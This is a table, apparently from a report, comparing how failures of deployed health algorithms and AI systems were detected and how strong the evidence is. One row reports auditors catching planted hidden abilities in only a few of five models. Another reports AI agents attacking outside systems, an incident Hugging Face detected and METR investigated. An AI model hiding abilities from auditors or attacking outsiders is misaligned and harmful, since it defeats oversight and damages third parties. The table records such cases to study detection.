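| Health scores that favour one group | Obermeyer and colleagues found one widely used score, after hospitals had adopted it | Independent records of how ill patients were | Strong for that score, with no rate for others |
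| Poor accuracy at a new site | Outside tests exposed the first Epic sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it | Tens of thousands of patient records | Strong for that product |
| Everyday misbehaviour by chatbots | OpenAI predicted the direction of large changes in forbidden content in 12 of 13 cases but got one rate wrong by 21 times | Forecasts that Williams and colleagues compared with real use | Moderate, because OpenAI checked its own forecasts |
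| Hidden abilities | Auditors judged 1 of 5 models correctly, then 2 of 5 | Planted flaws | Moderate as a warning about misses, weak as a rate for natural faults |
| Agents that attack outsiders | OpenAI's staff saw signs in May and June, but Hugging Face was first to detect the attack on its systems | Later harm, and the inquiry by METR | Strong for the events, with no reliable rate |
| Catastrophic failures rarer than one in a million uses | Unknown | None, because ordinary test samples are too small | None |
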